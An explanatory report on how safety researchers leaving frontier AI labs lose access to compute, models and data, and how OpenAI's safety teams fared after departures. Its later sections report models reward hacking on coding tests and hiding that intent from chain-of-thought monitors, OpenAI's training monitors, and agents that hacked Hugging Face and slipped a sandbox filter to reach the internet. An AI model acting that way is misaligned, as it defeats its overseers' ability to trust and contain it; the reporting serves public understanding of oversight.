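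The theorists have a related problem, since they can keep working without finding out whether they are right. In 2024, DeepMind's experiments contradicted what theory had led its researchers to expect, which no proof could have shown them. Shah and his colleagues said then that better theory would influence which versions of debate they tested. Prover-estimator debate is the sort of result they were hoping for. Two of the researchers behind it work at DeepMind, where they are much better placed than Irving to find out whether it works.

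## Contracts, compute, models and data: what has to be left behind

Geoffrey Irving could continue the theory of debate after leaving Google DeepMind because he had already published it. He had to leave the company's chips and unreleased models behind, as almost everyone who quits a frontier lab does. Researchers who leave can buy replacements for some of what they lose, but they need the lab's permission for the rest, and their contracts may limit what they can say about their past work.

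### Secrets and published work

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. At an AI lab, this can include training methods, unpublished code and even the results of failed experiments. Employees usually sign confidentiality agreements too, and their duties under both those agreements and trade secret law continue after they leave. They can still use their general skills, such as knowing how to design an experiment or work out why a training run has gone wrong.

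A researcher's skills can be hard to separate from a former lab's secrets. Suppose a researcher spends a year training models to debate, finds that one promising method never works, and leaves before the lab publishes anything. The researcher can avoid the method at a new job but may not be free to explain why, so new colleagues could waste months rediscovering the problem.

Researchers who leave a lab can keep using any method it has published, as anyone can, unless the lab has patented it. The lab still owns the copyright in code it publishes, but an open-source licence lets anyone copy and change that code, including former employees who wrote it. Leike's group at Anthropic could use OpenAI's weak-to-strong method as a baseline because the 2023 paper had described it in full.

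A lab's publication rules therefore affect how much of an agenda its staff can take with them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, according to Fortune (2026), that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some commercially sensitive papers about generative AI. The change made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products, as a lot of safety research does. A researcher who left just after finishing such a paper might have to wait six months before building on it openly.

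Companies are also suing more often over trade secrets, and their targets include former employees as well as competitors. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the increase to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protections for AI technology. In November 2026, OpenAI countersued Apple for trade secret theft (Hines, 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*).

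So far, courts have been fairly lenient toward companies that hire from rivals. In June 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a case in which Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets through former xAI employees. Even after rewriting its complaint once, xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used anything confidential, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Konduparty (2026) reports that the judge noted that asking candidates about their previous work is a routine part of hiring. In comments on the case reproduced by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the litigator Sarah Tishler said that suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and "even downloaded files" are not enough on their own.

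That reasoning protects the new employer more than the person who moves, since anyone who copies files before leaving can still face a separate claim. In practice, it also protects a small nonprofit less than OpenAI, because the nonprofit might not be able to afford a lawsuit it would eventually win.

### Non-competes in California and Britain

A non-compete clause bars people from joining or founding a rival for some time after they leave. With a few exceptions, California's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, including non-compete clauses in employment contracts, "no matter how narrowly tailored". Anthropic's founders could therefore leave OpenAI and start a direct competitor, and Leike could resign from OpenAI and join Anthropic in the same month.

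DeepMind is based in London, and Britain allows non-competes if they are reasonable. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (April 2025) described clauses that kept some staff from joining rivals such as OpenAI or Microsoft for months, especially if they had worked on its Gemini models. Some senior researchers faced a year of garden leave, in which people who have resigned are still paid but do not work. Google defended its terms as standard.

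A researcher who is paid not to work for a year will return to find that the models they knew are out of date and that former colleagues have moved on to other questions. The reported restrictions applied to joining rivals, so a move to a university or a nonprofit may have been easier.

Moving to California might help. A companion law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, makes these clauses unenforceable wherever and whenever they were signed, and lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce one. But a British court doesn't have to follow Californian law. Researchers on garden leave are also still employed by DeepMind, so a law against restrictions on former employees may not cover them.

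The restrictions seem to delay moves more than prevent them. Of the people who left DeepMind over a 12-month period, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to the data firm Zeki in Fortune. Those figures cover all employees, and the percentages may differ for safety researchers.

Britain may soon change its law on non-compete clauses. The UK government's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) invited comments on several possible reforms until February 2026. On October 9 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced legislation to stop non-competes acting as a "drag on innovation", according to Crane's *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (2026). The announcement followed a campaign by well-known people in British technology, according to Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups*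 (2026). Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, had published an open letter signed by 20 founders, Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

The campaigners also objected to long notice periods, and the government has said it will look at those too. It needs to, because a company that can't use a non-compete could get much the same result by requiring a year's notice and putting the employee on garden leave. Researchers can't rely on any of this yet. Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* found that the autumn Budget did little to explain what the government would do.

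### Promises not to criticize

OpenAI's old exit agreement was harsher than most. According to the first report on it, by Vox (quoted in Willison, 2024), the agreement banned former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

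Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then obtained company documents signed by Altman and other senior executives, which Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* takes to suggest that he did know. The signatures make his account harder to believe, but they don't prove he knew, because executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely.

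On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promise not to criticize the company. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it made an exception where the promise was mutual, so a few people whom OpenAI had agreed not to criticize may still be bound.

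DeepMind has had a similar dispute more recently. After two of its researchers resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work, British colleagues checked their own contracts and found the same lifelong ban on criticism, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause.

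Google told The Washington Post that it didn't plan to enforce the clause after people left, and it has begun to leave the clause out of new contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* notes that Google hasn't changed the old ones. One employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be to "basically intimidate people". If Google doesn't intend to use the clause, it could release everyone in writing, as OpenAI mostly did.

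British law overrides a worker's promise of silence when the worker makes a protected disclosure, for example by reporting a crime or a danger to health. A complaint that management gave interpretability research too few chips probably wouldn't qualify.

A ban on criticizing a former employer still lets researchers run experiments, but it makes it harder to find out why a research agenda lost support, since the people who know best can't say. It could also discourage former employees from publishing papers on dangerous faults in the company's models. This is a much bigger problem for auditors, whose job is to report such faults, than for alignment researchers.

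### What outsiders can spend on compute

Lost compute is easier to replace than most of what researchers leave behind, because anyone with enough money can rent chips. The UK AISI's Alignment Project began with £15 million, including £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services and grants of up to £1 million, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*. Anthropic also contributed compute, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI later added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), bringing the total to more than £27 million. A typical project gets between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

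The cloud credits are worth about $6.7 million. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour for a good AI chip, they would pay for about 250 chips for a year. When Amodei planned GPT-3, he wanted all 10,000 chips in Microsoft's supercomputer. Renting that many today would use up the credits in just over nine days. Each chip is now far more powerful, but the project's grant holders have to share the credits.

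Anthropic's compute commitments in 2026 came to roughly $800 billion. Even spread over ten years, that is $80 billion a year, 500 times the entire $160 million grant to Resolution. Most of this will go to training commercial models and serving customers, so research spending is a fairer comparison. OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone by late 2025. The table shows how long each source of outside funding would last at $5 billion a year.

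| Source of funding | Amount | Time it would last at $5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | 13 hours |
| Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight in 2024 | About $12 million | 21 hours |
| The Alignment Project, from all backers | About $36 million | 2.6 days |
| Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA | About $79 million | 6 days |
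| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | 12 days |

The figures for Open Philanthropy and ARIA come from Transformer. All these sums also have to cover salaries, so the real difference in compute is even larger.

But no safety team gets a lab's whole research budget. A team with 1% of a $5 billion budget would have $50 million a year. That is more than the Alignment Project, which supports many groups, but less than a third of Resolution's grant. So a well-funded nonprofit can compete on funding with a neglected team inside a lab, though not with the lab itself. Philanthropic funding is also growing quickly. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was about 13 times what it gave the whole field for technical alignment and oversight in 2024 (when it was called Open Philanthropy).

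Grants are also less flexible than a lab's budget. A grant holder usually has to describe experiments months in advance, while a lab team can ask for more chips when it has a good idea, although OpenAI repeatedly refused such requests from its superalignment team. Safe Superintelligence avoided the problem by raising billions from investors, but few researchers could do the same.

A small budget goes further than it used to. Anthropic's automated study of weak-to-strong training cost only $18,000. Groups that rely on AI agents this way still have to buy access to them, usually from the companies their researchers left.

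### Money from the labs

When OpenAI announced its gift to the Alignment Project, it agreed with much of Irving's case for working outside a lab. It wrote that labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of research, and it wanted to support ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as models grow. It kept for itself the research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute.

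Having outsiders prove theorems while labs run the experiments on frontier models is a sensible division of labour, and OpenAI deserves credit for paying for research that could show its own approach to be wrong. But the arrangement also suits the company, because if labs run all the experiments, they can decide which theorems to take seriously.

OpenAI says it had no influence over which projects its money supported. The selection process already existed and experts had already reviewed the proposals, which protects the current round well against company influence. But OpenAI provided about a fifth of the fund, so the organizers have some reason to stay on good terms with the company before the next round. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, also sits on the project's advisory board.

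UK AISI has a harder problem, because it also tests frontier models for safety, under voluntary agreements with the labs (Fortune, 2025). When the institute began a research partnership with Google DeepMind, Fortune asked William Isaac, DeepMind's director of responsibility, how it would affect the institute's objectivity. Isaac didn't answer directly, but said that the partnership was a separate relationship, more about future questions than present models, and that the researchers would publish their results. The institute judges the products of companies that could end its access, and at least one of them helps to fund its grants, though this doesn't mean that it softens its findings.

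Labs have more control over fellowships they run themselves. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentors from the company. Fellows have to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. They receive credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). OpenAI announced the programme hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams.

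The fellowship could produce good research, but it would be poorly suited to the superalignment team's work. It lasts less than five months, and most of its priority topics, such as robustness, privacy and severe misuse, concern systems that already exist. Fellows may also hope for a job at OpenAI afterwards, which gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing the company even if nobody asks them to. Much would depend on whether OpenAI can delay a paper or choose its subject.

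### Four levels of access to a model

With query access, a researcher can send prompts to a model and read its answers. This is enough to find out whether the model flatters people, helps with dangerous requests or argues well in a debate. Anyone who can pay has query access to a company's public models. But researchers can't use it to explain why a model behaves as it does. Companies also update and retire their models, so an outsider may be unable to repeat an experiment a year later.

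Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Some companies sell it as a service, in which customers send their examples and the company trains a private copy of the model without revealing its parameters. This lets outsiders study how training changes behaviour. For example, researchers used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on insecure code and found that the resulting model sometimes praised dictators. But the company decides which models to offer and which examples to accept, and customers usually start from a finished assistant. Some research needs the base model, the version that exists before a company trains it to be an assistant. Anthropic used one to test weak-to-strong training on Claude Sonnet 4.

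Interpretability researchers need white-box access because they have to record a model's internal activity and often change it to see what happens. Researchers may also need it to tell whether a model is holding back in a debate. Those outside the labs mostly have to use open-weight models, and they can build a tool on a small one without knowing whether it works on Claude or GPT.

How early someone gets access to a model is separate from how deep that access is. Someone might have only query access to a model that is months from release, or white-box access to an open-weight model that is two years old. Evaluators need early access to find dangers before they reach the public. UK AISI has tested some models before release under its voluntary agreements, and METR obtained three weeks of deep access at OpenAI in 2026. The labs could have refused in both cases.

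| Level of access | Research that needs it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Tests of behaviour, simple debates, resistance to jailbreaks | Anyone, for public models |
| Fine-tuning | Studies of how training changes behaviour | Anyone, for open-weight models and some commercial ones |
| White-box | Interpretability, detecting hidden knowledge or goals | Anyone, for open-weight models, but mainly lab staff for closed ones |
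| Unreleased models | Safety tests before release, research on the newest abilities | Lab staff and a few evaluators the lab has chosen |

Early access matters more if labs keep their best models private. When a company releases every model soon after training, outsiders lose little by waiting a few months. But if it keeps a model private for a year, they may be studying systems that its own researchers have already moved on from. Resolution's founders expect such delays and expect labs to demand strong security.

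The labs have good reasons to ask for this security. A thief who copied a model's parameters could remove its safeguards, and an honest but careless research group might let others misuse a dangerous model. But security costs nearly the same for a small group as for a large one. Suppose isolated computers, background checks and round-the-clock monitoring cost $2 million a year (an invented figure). A nonprofit with 60 researchers would pay about $33,000 per researcher. A group of four who had just left a lab would pay $500,000 per person, and even the largest Alignment Project grant wouldn't cover the full $2 million.

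Small groups can avoid some of this expense by working on the lab's own computers, or by sending code for the lab's staff to run. The lab then sees every experiment before anyone else and can stop the ones it doesn't like. That may be acceptable for a study of how neural networks learn, but it is a serious drawback for a group that left to be independent.

### Logs, incidents and training histories

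Researchers who leave can replace some of a lab's data. They can collect preference data by paying people to compare pairs of answers. At an assumed dollar per comparison, 100,000 comparisons would cost $100,000, which a medium-sized grant could cover. Researchers can also use public data, as Anthropic's automated researchers did for most of their experiments.

Usage logs are much harder to replace. They record what people ask a model to do and how it responds outside of tests. A lab can search millions of real conversations to find out how often its model deceives people, while an outsider has to invent situations and hope they are realistic. Labs can't simply publish the logs, because they contain people's medical worries, business plans and family arguments.

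One partial substitute is WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free use. But people who know that strangers will read their conversations may leave out the most revealing ones. WildChat also contains only chats, while many of the most worrying incidents now involve agents that work for hours inside a corporate customer's computer systems. Logs of that work may contain the customer's trade secrets.

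Incident records are a lab's notes on what went wrong, including near misses. METR could investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but outsiders usually learn only of incidents that a company discloses or a victim notices. They therefore can't calculate how often things go wrong. If a lab recorded 100 incidents and published five, a reader couldn't tell whether those five were typical, unusually serious or just the least embarrassing. Joe Benton's proposal to make companies report accidents and near misses would help small research groups most, because they have the least chance of negotiating access.

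A training history includes saved copies of a model from different stages of its training, the data it learned from, and the changes its makers made along the way. With a full history, researchers who catch a model cheating can find when it started and what the model was learning at the time. Without one, they have only the finished model, which makes it hard to work out how the cheating developed.

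Some open models do come with a record of their training. In 2023 the nonprofit EleutherAI released its Pythia models with their training data and 154 copies of each model saved during training. They are a good resource for people who study how networks learn, as some of Resolution's founders do. But even the largest has only 12 billion parameters, and none went through the long reinforcement learning that turns today's models into capable agents. They would be of little use for studying how an agent learns to hide its mistakes.

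People who leave a lab often remember some of this information. They may know roughly how often a fault appeared or which change to the training seemed to cause it. If the lab never published it, confidentiality may prevent them from telling their new colleagues, and an honest researcher might steer a project towards an answer without being able to explain why.

### One question, four studies

How much a researcher loses by leaving depends on the kind of research. Suppose someone leaves a lab to continue studying whether debate can make a model more honest. The table lists four studies that would help answer that question. The costs are rough guesses, meant to show the scale. The estimate for small models is close to what Anthropic spent on its automated study.

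| Study | Rough cost | Access needed | Where researchers can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theory paper:** prove that honest debaters win under a new set of rules | $300,000, nearly all for salaries | Published papers | Almost anywhere |
| **Small open-weight models:** train two models to debate and measure how often a weaker judge gets the right answer | $20,000 for compute, plus salaries | White-box access to models that anyone can download | A university, a nonprofit or a company with rented chips |
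| **Production model:** give a commercial model the same training and compare it with the company's usual version | $1 million | The base model, the company's training software and its data | The lab that owns the model, or outside with its agreement |
| **New frontier training run:** train a new model with debate throughout and see whether it stays honest as it becomes more capable | $1 billion or more | Everything in the previous study, plus control over the whole training process | A few frontier labs |

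One large Alignment Project grant, worth about $1.3 million, could easily pay for the theory and the experiment on small models. It could nearly pay for the test on a production model as well, but the main obstacle there is getting the lab's consent, since no lab sells access to its base model and training data at a price a researcher could pay. Even with $160 million, Resolution may therefore be unable to run a study that a junior employee at Anthropic might be able to start next week.

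Losing the production test matters because promising methods can fail there, as one from Anthropic's automated researchers did on Sonnet 4.

Leaving makes much less difference to researchers' access to frontier training runs. Few safety researchers would have got one anyway, because management would have to risk its next product on an untested method. The nearest affordable substitute is to train several models of increasing size and see whether the method's effect grows or shrinks. If the largest costs a thousandth as much as a frontier model, that is about $1 million. Researchers can then extrapolate the trend to larger models, as they already do to predict performance. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI believing that some safety problems appear only in large models, and extrapolating from small ones could miss such problems completely.

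Groups outside the labs can still publish their theory and results on small models, and someone at a lab can then test the method on a production model. The outsiders pay nothing for the test, and the lab can keep its secrets. But it requires someone at the lab who understands the work, has spare compute and is still interested in the result.

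## What happens to safety work at the lab that is left

The people at a frontier lab who could test outsiders' methods are often the ones who leave. Departures could therefore weaken the lab's remaining safety research, but they could also alarm managers into improving it. OpenAI is the best test of both ideas because it has lost safety staff in several waves since 2020.

### Exit and voice

The pessimistic argument comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks were taking their freight. Economists had mostly trusted exit to prevent this, since a firm that loses customers has to improve or close. But the railways had public money to fall back on, and the customers who switched to trucks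 were the ones who would have complained loudest.

The same can happen to any organization whose most demanding members leave first. In an excerpt reprinted in *The Social Contract*, Hirschman (1994) describes voice as "fatally weakened" by such departures. Suppose a lab has 30 safety researchers, ten of whom regularly challenge management, and 14 people leave. If they leave at random, about five of the 16 who remain will be challengers. If the challengers leave first, the lab will still have 16 safety researchers, but nobody will be left to object when it cuts a safety test short.

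Hirschman also explained how exit can help. A firm does best with a mix of alert customers, whose departure warns it of a problem, and inert ones, who keep it in business while it fixes the problem. By analogy, a few resignations might warn a lab's managers while the remaining staff keep the research going, and the vacancies might go to people with better ideas. This works only if the managers want to keep their critics. Hirschman pointed out that a lazy monopoly may welcome a little competition, because competitors take away its most troublesome customers.

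### OpenAI after the departures of 2020–21

OpenAI recovered quickly from its first big loss. Anthropic's founders left at the end of 2020, and Paul Christiano left in January 2021. That month OpenAI hired Jan Leike, who had worked with Christiano and Dario Amodei on learning from human preferences.

A year later OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. In August 2022 the company announced a larger effort in three parts: training models on human feedback, training them to help people judge other models' work, and eventually having them do alignment research. The superalignment team grew out of the third part.

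Even interpretability research resumed at OpenAI after Chris Olah took that agenda to Anthropic. By 2023, a group at OpenAI was using GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2.

All this fits the optimistic prediction well, but OpenAI had strong reasons to replace the people it lost, because RLHF made its models much easier to sell. Few other labs at the time offered a safety researcher a frontier model to work on, so OpenAI could recruit someone like Leike without much competition.

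### From about 30 safety staff to about 16

By 2024 Anthropic was an obvious alternative for anyone unhappy at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Goldman in August that the number of people there working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. Those who left included Leike, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who were among the most senior.

Kokotajlo's count depends on who he thought was working on AGI safety, and many other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models. But he also described the loss of voice that Hirschman's argument predicts. He said the people most concerned with AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized", that researchers who tried to publish on its risks felt a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what could be published. He warned those who stayed about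 groupthink, since what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there believe and have an incentive to believe.

He regretted not leaving sooner, so he was not a neutral witness. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. But independent evidence also points to friction over publishing. According to Fortune (2024), before the board fired Sam Altman in 2023, he attacked Helen Toner, a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI. If a director could be attacked for such a paper, an ordinary researcher might well hesitate to publish one.

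OpenAI set up a board committee on safety and security in May 2024, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to the board. These steps increased the board's oversight of safety but did not replace the researchers who had left.

### Three reorganizations

OpenAI broke up or merged three more safety groups between October 2024 and July 2026, after closing the superalignment team.

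| Date | Group | Where its people or work went | What its leader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Part to the chief economist, the rest to other teams | Miles Brundage left for nonprofit policy research |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment, seven people | Other teams | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist", then resigned in July |
| July 2026 | Safety systems | Under a new vice president of research and safety | Johannes Heidecke left |

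AGI Readiness advised OpenAI's executives on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Fortune reported that when Brundage left, some of the group's work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but that Brundage didn't say where the rest of the staff would go. He was also handing some projects to Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. That team lasted 16 months, so anyone still working on those projects in early 2026 had to move them again.

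Closing OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was probably less damaging to alignment research than the team's name suggests. TNW calls the team superalignment's successor, but Platformer, which broke the news of the closure, says OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. That work is different from figuring out how to supervise a system smarter than its supervisors, so closing the team may not have ended any experiments.

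The July 2026 merger affected more people. Heidecke had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, soon after Anthropic's founders left, and became head of safety systems in 2024 when Lilian Weng departed. He was therefore the kind of successor the optimistic argument predicts. His teams trained models to behave well and tested them for dangerous abilities. They now report to Mia Glaese, who was already OpenAI's head of alignment, and Saachi Jain is interim head of safety systems.

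Gizmodo reported that Achiam had resigned only days before the news about Heidecke. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left by mid-August after less than a year. Several business executives left in the same period. An unnamed source told Axios that the departures were viewed as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. That may be true of some of the departures, but nobody has offered evidence that it applied to the safety staff.

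### OpenAI's reasons for the merger

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, attributed the change mainly to the company's faster pace. In a memo that WIRED obtained, he told staff that demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner after training. He also argued that safety staff should help shape models and launches earlier.

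There is a good practical case for the merger. Suppose it takes six weeks to correct a fault by retraining a model. A separate safety team that first sees the model three weeks before launch can ask for a delay or add a filter, but it can't get the fault corrected in time. A team that works with the model's developers from the beginning might prevent the fault. OpenAI also chose its head of alignment to lead the merged organization, when it could have chosen someone from products.

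Critics of the merger made an equally plausible argument in TNW that safety teams within research have less independence and less power to delay a release. A commentator writing as aidatumpoint adds in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Chen's explanation treats speed as both the cause of the problem and a reason not to slow down. Glaese reports to Chen, whose job is to produce better models. If Glaese and the researchers training a model disagree about whether it is ready, Chen manages both sides.

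But safety staff at OpenAI didn't have the final say before the merger either. Under the April 2025 version of the company's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So the merger probably changed who argues for caution, and how early, more than it changed who decides.

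One decision since the merger counts against the critics. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that around the start of October, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. Safety tests could evidently still stop a product, but OpenAI's agents had by then caused a series of public incidents, which would have made a failed test unusually hard to ignore.

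### Monitoring what models write as they reason

The most useful evidence about the researchers who stayed is what they published. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers including Bowen Baker and Leo Gao published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They used one model to catch another cheating on programming tasks, for instance by making a program stop early so that its tests appeared to pass. The monitoring model read the other's chain of thought, the long series of reasoning steps that modern models often write out before they answer.

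A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%. The model sometimes wrote openly that it planned to cheat. The monitor was GPT-4o, which was weaker than the model it was watching, so the study directly addressed the superalignment team's question.

The researchers then tried penalizing the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. At first the model cheated less. With more training, it kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed this, which made the monitor much less useful. The researchers recommended that developers avoid training strongly against what a monitor finds in a model's chain of thought, even if this leaves the model somewhat less well behaved.

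Baker and Gao both co-wrote the 2023 weak-to-strong paper. After OpenAI closed the superalignment team, they continued to work on its research question there, while Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner did so at Anthropic. By this rough measure, as much of the old team continued the work at OpenAI as at Anthropic. This also supports Kokotajlo's remark to Goldman that some people had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

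OpenAI now uses monitoring to guard its own training. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a system with several stages:

1. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step.
2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
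3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and must otherwise pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If a set of training runs used 10,000 chips to generate the models' answers, monitoring would need about 2,000 more. This is a large, continuing expense to protect against the models OpenAI is training today. It is separate from the fifth of its compute that OpenAI once promised the superalignment team for research on future systems.

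The system's weakness is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect its real goals, as researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found. Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. The March 2025 study, which he co-wrote, explains why that matters.

### Two pauses in training

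OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause came after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The company suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. As it rebuilt its research systems, it moved safety and alignment work to the new ones first, a rare public sign that this work was getting priority for computing resources.

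The second pause came in September. An agent being trained to search the web was supposed to see only a stored copy of it. On September 20 the agent found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI had written a safety case for this kind of training. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption was false, which is a serious failure. But because OpenAI had written the assumption down, its staff could see at once that the safety case no longer held and that other training runs might have the same problem.

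Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways as they become more capable. Geoffrey Irving's group at UK AISI had been working on safety cases for alignment since 2024. Whether or not OpenAI took the idea from them, a researcher who leaves a lab can evidently work on something the lab later needs.

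Training resumed on October 1. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that staff could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

These pauses were expensive, and a company with no effective safety staff left would probably not have carried them out so thoroughly. But both followed a failure. OpenAI announced the second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Hirschman's argument is about whether anyone inside an organization can get a problem fixed before it becomes that obvious, and the pauses offer little reassurance that they can.

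David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, concluded that the company was still moving too fast. He resigned that autumn and published his reasons in *The Atlantic*. Constantin recounts that Robinson praised his former colleagues but wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thinks is no longer safe. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

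Hirschman thought that people who made a spectacle of leaving could be "closer to voice" than those who left quietly. A public resignation may put more pressure on a company than another internal memo, but a researcher can resign from it only once.

### People who moved to OpenAI

The clearest example of OpenAI replacing lost safety expertise from a rival is Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic to run OpenAI's Preparedness team. According to Platformer, Barret Zoph, who left OpenAI on the day the Mission Alignment team was announced, had also returned by February 2026, but he is not known as a safety researcher.

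Christiano returned in September 2026 as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may matter more than either move. Someone who leaves a lab can apparently regain influence there, at least if they have built a strong reputation since leaving.

### Why the effect of leaving is hard to measure

Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done if Leike, Sutskever and the others had stayed. They might have insisted on better containment and prevented the Hugging Face attack, or management might have kept refusing their requests until an accident forced it to listen. Their public criticism may also have done some good by making OpenAI more anxious to show that it took safety seriously.

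Anthropic hired several of the departing researchers, but comparing it with OpenAI can't settle how their leaving affected OpenAI's safety work, because the two companies have different models, managers and incidents. Outside reviewers rate Anthropic higher on safety, as one would expect if safety researchers improve the company they join. But Anthropic already attracted people who cared about safety, and its models too have attacked real computer systems. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause on its own, while OpenAI, without most of its superalignment team, later paused twice.

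The public record also covers team names much better than budgets. Suppose a lab gives its safety team 1% of its compute. If it closes the team, moves the members into research and gives their projects 3%, the press will report the end of a safety team, even though the researchers have three times as much compute. If the lab instead keeps the team but cuts its compute to 0.1%, the press may report nothing, even though this deprioritizes the work far more.

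Outsiders learned about the superalignment team's shortage of compute because several people who knew its work talked to a reporter. There is no similar account of the budgets before and after the 2026 merger. Axios reported in August that Wired had described the reorganization of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models as messy, but that doesn't show whether the teams gained or lost money. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing how many people work on each safety question and how much compute they use. Until it does, the best evidence is the papers those researchers publish, and papers on work begun after the merger may not appear until 2027.
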